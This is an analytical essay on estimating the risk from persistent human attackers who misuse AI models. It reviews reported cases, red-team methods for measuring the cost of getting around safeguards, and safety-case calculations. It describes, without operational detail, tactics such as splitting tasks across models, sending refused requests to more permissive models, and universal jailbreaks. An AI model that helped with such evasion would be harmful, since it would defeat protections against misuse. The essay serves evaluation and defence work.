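### Why attackers use several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that a growing number of malicious users appeared to combine models. For example, a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. This may have nothing to do with refusals, since different models are good at different things.

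A network of fake dating apps described in Anthropic's 2026 report also worked this way. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, another model edited the photographs, and a smaller one suggested replies to paid workers. Claude could not make live video calls, so the workers made them, and people were still needed to convince suspicious users.

One platform served life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Its operator programmed it to use a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform passed the whole request to that model, whereas the attacker in the experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt divided the work between models. The platform's users therefore lost whatever Claude would have done better.

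Many attackers may not need a leading closed model. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen such attacks increase since September. The attackers pair automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

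This evidence is valuable because some of it comes from organisations that were attacked, not only from companies that sell models. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. For these attackers, the relevant gain is in the number of attacks they can carry out, which a test of whether a model can complete one attack would not measure.

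### Scientists, not novices

Anthropic's five biology cases all involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments that could have made a dangerous virus more of a threat. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weakest models. Claude helped to analyse data and plan studies, and the company judged the uplift "primarily clerical".

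That judgement rests on the conversations and on what Anthropic knows about the two older models involved. It seems plausible, but Anthropic could not observe how the researcher would have worked without the models. In another case, a user had the much newer Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. This probably saved a good deal of time, but much work remains between writing an application and carrying out the experiments.

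These cases show that scientists will spend weeks using AI on sensitive research and will go to some trouble to get access. They can't show whether persistence would help a novice in the laboratory, because none of the scientists was a novice. Anthropic does not consider them evidence of an imminent biological threat.

### How much could they have done alone?

The case of a French-speaking activist is stronger evidence that AI can help an individual. Working alone, the activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and their suppliers, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic argues that campaigns like this would previously have required a team. That may well be right, but it compares the activist with what attackers in general used to manage. To estimate the uplift for this activist, we would need to know how many of the 14 they could have accessed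 with ordinary hacking tools or an open-weight model.

In another case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government who could not speak Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Without Claude, the operator might have used an interpreter or another translation model, so Claude may have made the operation much cheaper without being what made it possible.

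### What published cases leave out

Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse", so readers can't use them to estimate how often attackers split tasks or retry. A developer also chooses which of its failures and successes to publish, and may have commercial reasons to stress either the power of its models or the strength of its protections.

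Differences in detection rates skew the known cases even before anyone chooses which to publish. Suppose 100 people misuse a model by splitting their tasks and another 100 ask openly. If the developer catches 10 of the first group and 50 of the second, people who split their tasks make up only 17% of known cases, although they are half of the misusers.

Persistence can also work against attackers by making them more likely to be noticed. In the 2025 espionage campaign, sustained activity eventually triggered detection, whereas someone who asked three questions and left might never have attracted attention. The people who get caught may also be the careless ones. One hacker in the 2026 report had left passwords and a server address exposed. More careful attackers may use models more effectively, or they may avoid the large developers' services altogether.

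Collecting more cases would not remove this problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise the AI's work, not by their technical skill. It then adjusted its detection systems to look for this behaviour. Later samples will therefore probably contain more such users, even if such users have not become more common.

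A developer's records also cover only the use of its own service. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a mass-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and banned the account. The finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not stop the system from being used, and Anthropic cannot see what the operators ask it to do.

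## How can a test score be turned into an estimate for a persistent attacker?

The attackers in these cases ranged from a lone activist to a well-funded group working for a state, so no single estimate could fit them all. An evaluator can instead describe one attacker, work out how much effort that attacker could put into a task, and measure how often the model succeeds with that much effort.

### Start with what the attacker can spend

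A useful description covers the attacker's skill, money and time, the models and accounts they can use, and their verifier. Whichever resource runs out first sets the number of attempts, k. If the attempts run one after another,

k = the smallest of (money / cost per attempt), (time / time per attempt) and (accounts × attempts per account before a ban).

Suppose an amateur historian uses an AI agent to identify people in old photographs, and the cheesemaker from the earlier example is still trying to recreate lost recipes.

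| | Historian | Cheesemaker |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $200 | $2,000 |
| Time | Two months | Nine weeks |
| One attempt | An agent run of up to 50 million tokens, costing $10 | A trial cheese, which ripens for three weeks |
| Models and accounts | One of each | One of each |
| Verifier | Recognises 60% of right answers | Recognises 60% of right recipes, because bad milk can spoil the cheese |
| Attempts | 20, when the money runs out | 3, when the time runs out |

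More tokens would hardly help the cheesemaker, so a test that raises only the token budget is nearly useless for that case. The same test is informative about the historian, who would not benefit from more time.

Wei and colleagues distinguish between the computing an attacker uses to improve an agent beforehand and the computing used on the target itself. The same preparation can help with attacks on many targets, so an evaluator who counts all of it against the budget for a single attack will underestimate how much computing an attacker with many targets can justify using.

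Wei and colleagues also give a legal reason for using budgets. American courts may expect developers to consider foreseeable modifications of their models, and SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered models modified with less than a set amount of computing.

Their attacker gets no outside help, because help would make it harder to tell how much of the risk comes from the model. That is sensible for measuring the model's contribution, but an estimate of whether a real attacker will succeed has to include the textbooks, colleagues and other models the attacker would use.

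### From measured success to an estimate

Suppose the evaluator knows p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for every task. If the user recognises a share r of the right answers, each attempt produces a recognised success with probability r × p, and the chance of at least one in k attempts is

1 − (1 − r × p)^k.

In the two-group test, p was 10% for half of the tasks and zero for the rest, so the single-query score is 5% however many attempts a user makes. For the historian, the impossible half might be photographs of people who appear in no surviving record. With r at 60%, each attempt at a solvable task has a 6% chance of a recognised success. Twenty attempts raise this chance to 71%, or about 35% over the whole test, while the cheesemaker's three attempts raise it to 17%, or about 8% overall.

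This formula does not account for users who accept wrong answers, attempts that are not independent, or users who learn from failure. The table shows how much each could matter.

| Assumption | 20 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The user recognises every right answer | 44% | 14% |
| The user recognises 60% of right answers, at random | 35% | 8% |
| The user recognises every right answer on 60% of tasks and none on the others | 26% | 8% |
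| As in the second row, but the user also accepts 5% of wrong answers and acts on the first answer they accept | 25% | 8% |
| As in the second row, but p rises by one percentage point after each failure on a solvable task | 46% | 9% |

With three attempts, the estimate stays between 8% and 9% unless the verifier is perfect. With twenty, it ranges from 25% to 46%. The more attempts an attacker has, the more an evaluator needs to know about how that attacker checks answers and learns from mistakes. The table also doesn't show the harm to the attacker from accepting wrong answers. On the impossible tasks, a user who accepts 5% of wrong answers has a 64% chance of acting on one within twenty attempts.

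The evaluator also has to measure p, which takes more runs than many tests include. If p is 10% for a task, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, and the task will then look impossible. To estimate what an attacker could do in twenty attempts, an evaluator should make at least twenty attempts at each task, and preferably more.

### When to stop testing

An evaluator can stop testing at the attacker's budget, or earlier if success has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues set a threshold for token budgets of one percentage point per tenfold increase, which also works for attempts. With a perfect verifier, going from 20 to 40 attempts on the two-group test adds 5.3 points, a rate of about 18 points per tenfold increase. Going from 50 to 100 adds a quarter of a point, a rate below the threshold.

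More attempts may still succeed after a curve flattens. If p on the tasks that seem impossible were one in 100,000, the curve would still look flat at 100 attempts, but 100,000 attempts would solve 63% of those tasks. Forecasts of rare outputs are better suited to such cases. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may also come from the test's limits on turns or time, so an evaluator should check whether the curve rises again when those limits are relaxed.

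AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success. That saves money, but it would end the test too soon to represent an attacker with one valuable target.

AISI also sees a need for methods that predict the results of long runs from short ones. These would make testing much cheaper, but a forecast can miss a plateau that appears only in longer runs.

### What developers report

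Developers' safety documents from late 2026 contain parts of such an estimate, scattered across separate tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a direct test of persistence. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in browser software, the model made five runs per flaw in each of two modes, with up to 300 turns per run. In one mode, it worked until it decided to stop. In the other, if it stopped early without full success, the test program told it to keep trying.

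The model averaged 11.80 of 16 milestones in the ordinary mode and 12.61 with the reminder, a gain of about 7%. Anyone could add such a reminder, so the gain is a fair estimate of what the simplest kind of persistence adds on this test.

Across both modes, 222 of the 410 runs (54%) succeeded completely. That total does not show what a persistent attacker could do, because the effect of retrying depends on how the successes were spread across the flaws. If the model succeeded every time on about 22 of the flaws and never on the others, retrying would add nothing. If it had a 54% chance on every flaw, ten attempts at each would succeed on practically all of them. A table of successes for each flaw would show which case is closer to the truth.

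For another security test, ExploitGym, Anthropic reports results with limits of two hours and six hours, which gives two points on a capability curve.

In biology, Anthropic relied more on people. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours planning a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of the two specialist teams from that of the three led by general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

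The exercise shows what skilled people can do with a model in two working days, but some of the documented users persisted for weeks. It also had no group working without the model, so it relies on participants' opinions instead of a measured baseline. Anthropic's expert ratings have a similar weakness. Of three chemistry experts who rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero out of four, so an average score would not reflect any expert's experience.

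*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a larger exercise, also lasting 16 hours, with the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Time saved is a useful measure because an evaluator can compare it with the time an attacker has. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so much of the time saved was on plans that the graders did not think would work.

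Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but objects that the company has not made clear what result would have crossed it. The objection is fair, because a developer that sets the threshold after seeing the results can always find a reason why the latest increase is not enough.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card uses best-of-five scoring in one security test and reports jailbreak tests with adaptive attackers separately from those with fixed prompts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several newer biology tests. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

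That skill matters most to people who get few attempts. If a model helped the cheesemaker choose better recipes, so that p on the solvable ones rose from 10% to 20%, the estimate for three attempts would rise from 8% to 16%. Six attempts at the original p would give about the same estimate but take nine weeks longer.

Outside evaluators have less time than many attackers. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after it started. An attacker can keep trying for as long as the model remains available.

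The number of attempts developers allow has varied widely. According to a comparison by Wei and colleagues, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per security task in the tests for its 2025 o3 and o4-mini system card, and Anthropic allowed 30 for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. Neither let the attacker rewrite prompts after failures or train the model further. In 2026 Anthropic used five runs per flaw, but each run is much longer, so this is not necessarily a weaker test. The three figures cannot be compared without knowing what an attempt involved.

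### Counting safeguards as a cost

Many capability tests switch off a model's safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that its results therefore do not show how the models perform in public use. To estimate the risk from the public version, an evaluator also needs to know how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards.

If refusals raised the historian's cost per useful run from $10 to $20, the budget would cover ten attempts, and the estimate would fall from 35% to 23%. At $40 per run, it would fall to 13%. The cheesemaker would lose almost nothing by spending an extra afternoon rewording questions, because the cheese still takes three weeks to ripen. Safeguards that only cause delay therefore offer less protection where something else already limits the pace.

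Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn this idea into an estimate of yearly risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer and follows the five steps of AISI's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, which begin with describing the attacker and end with a safety case. The calculation works as follows:

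1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask.
2. A red team, people whom the developer pays to get around the safeguards, tries to obtain answers. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
3. The developer plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent.
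4. A separate team measures how much time an attacker would lose to account bans, and the developer adds this to the curves.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the time an attacker would need to get around the safeguards for r requests.
6. The developer uses E(r) to work out how much the delay lowers an attacker's chance of success, and from that the yearly risk.

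The last step needs a curve for the unprotected model, p_pre(t), which gives the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the project. If an attacker would make Q requests per day with that model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) longer:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attackers per year, D is the expected damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. Uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no AI model. (The printed formula for the no-AI case uses the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake, since the paper defines a separate curve for people without AI.)

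Suppose a newspaper pays $1,000 to everyone who solves its treasure hunt, and a chatbot's developer has agreed to block help with it. Each year, 100 people try. Half of them give up after 10 hours and half after 40. With safeguards, people spend three hours rewording their requests for every hour of useful help, so 40 hours gets them only as far as 10 hours would without safeguards.

| | Chance of success after 10 hours | Chance of success after 40 hours | Expected payout per year |
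|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2% | 10% | $6,000 |
| Chatbot without safeguards | 30% | 60% | $45,000 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 8% | 30% | $19,000 |

The safeguards cut the chatbot's uplift from $39,000 to $13,000. People who keep going for 40 hours account for $10,000 of the remainder. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people would persist that long, which experts have to guess.

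The safeguards may also weaken after release. If someone posts a wording that gets past every refusal (a universal jailbreak), attackers no longer need the extra three hours, and the expected payout returns towards $45,000. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working while the model is in use, and the developer to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects.

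### What the safety case leaves out

Several assumptions in this calculation exclude behavior that makes persistent attackers dangerous. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker aims for a fixed number of requests per day and gains nothing from making more, which rules out most of the benefit of retrying. They also assume that the attacker makes the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model, but splitting a task changes the requests.

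The red team can partly make up for this because its members may use any input that yields the information in the original request, which lets them split tasks too. E(r) will reflect the time splitting takes if they do it well, but if they never think of it, the developer will overestimate the protection the safeguards give. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious enough values for the estimate's inputs.

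The calculation covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on a project. This excludes groups like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign. It also fits some cyberattacks badly, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardest simulated network took less than six hours. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify when a few requests or a few days are enough to cause serious harm.

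Taken literally, the formula can also overstate how well safeguards work. If getting around them takes long enough, p_post falls below the chance of success without AI, and the uplift becomes negative. A sensible attacker would stop using the model, so the estimate should never fall below the no-AI level.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is mainly useful because it makes a developer state how much delay it expects the safeguards to cause. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 shows why this would help. Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, passes requests that its filters flag as risky cyber work to an older model, Opus 4.8. Since the filters consistently flagged the capability tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic also says that getting around its cyber safeguards is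 extremely difficult but not impossible. With an estimate of how many hours that takes, readers could tell which attackers the conclusion applies to.

A measurement of safeguards also applies only to the version tested. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the weakness in the model without its outer filters.

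### Correcting scores with human trials

All of these estimates start from what a model can do alone, but people using a model often achieve less. A developer could try to correct for this by taking an earlier trial, dividing the performance of people using the model by that of the model alone, and multiplying the new model's score by the result.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, that ratio was about 0.5 on the molecular biology test, 0.7 on LAB-Bench, 1.0 on the pathogen test and 2.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. A developer could therefore use the same trial and range of models to justify halving a score or more than doubling it, depending on the test chosen.

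A ratio can also give a wrong estimate when the model improves, even if its users stay the same. The birdwatcher in the earlier example was right 55% of the time with a chatbot that was right 50% of the time, a ratio of 1.1. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, this ratio predicts 99%, but the birdwatcher would be right only 83% of the time.

The error can just as easily be in the opposite direction, because newer models may be easier to use well. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that participants in a virology planning trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. A correction based on the Opus 4.6 group would have made Mythos Preview look less useful than it was. The change was even larger in RAND's security challenges, where operators needed hardly any security knowledge once agents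 replaced chatbots.

Multiplying a test score by a ratio cannot correct a score of zero. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the control model in AISI's Zero Energy tests, scored zero. Any multiple of that score would have wrongly predicted failure for GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed all 12 tests.

It would be safer to measure people's behaviours separately, such as how often they accept a right answer or notice a wrong one, and combine these rates with the new model's score. For the better chatbot, combining the birdwatcher's two rates with its score correctly predicts 83%. But even these rates may change, because a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Developers therefore need to repeat at least a small trial whenever a model's abilities or tools change substantially.

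Such trials are expensive, and Anthropic sometimes omits them for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping a trial is reasonable for one small improvement, but after several such improvements, the most recent trial may have tested a much weaker model than the current one.

### How large should the budget be?

Some of the most generous tests don't reflect the conditions real attackers face. In part of the study by McFadyen and colleagues, for example, models got immediate, perfect feedback, which a person attacking a live network or working in a laboratory rarely gets. If a developer treats the highest score from such a test as the expected outcome, it may restrict a useful model for little benefit. Clymer and colleagues likewise warn that overly cautious estimates can amount to crying wolf.

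Small budgets are also misleading, and a budget that was realistic when chosen can soon become too small. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price and up to 30% faster output than the previous versions. For twice the standard price, customers can also use a mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast. In that mode, a six-hour test could produce as much output as 15 hours at the standard speed. A limit in hours is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the speed and the number of tokens.

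These arguments conflict only if the evaluator has to choose a single budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of a capability curve are informative, because large budgets show what well-resourced attackers could achieve and small ones show what everyone else could. An evaluator can run the test up to a large budget, then mark the points on the curve that correspond to particular attackers. The evaluator should report results with perfect feedback as an upper limit, beside results for attackers who have to check their own answers.

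Comparisons over time should be made at both equal computing budgets and equal spending. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at the same computing budgets, which shows how the models themselves have changed. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens for a similar reason. But an attacker has a fixed amount of money, and if prices fall by half, the same money buys twice as many tokens. To track the risk from that attacker, an evaluator should also compare what the attacker could do with $200 last year with what they can do with it now.

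AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and McFadyen and colleagues add the rules for submitting answers and receiving feedback to that list. The attacker estimates in this section would also require the number of successes and attempts on each task, and the share of correct answers that users recognised. With those figures, a reader who expects an attacker to have $2,000 instead of $200 could calculate a new estimate, or at least see that the testing did not go far enough to support one.
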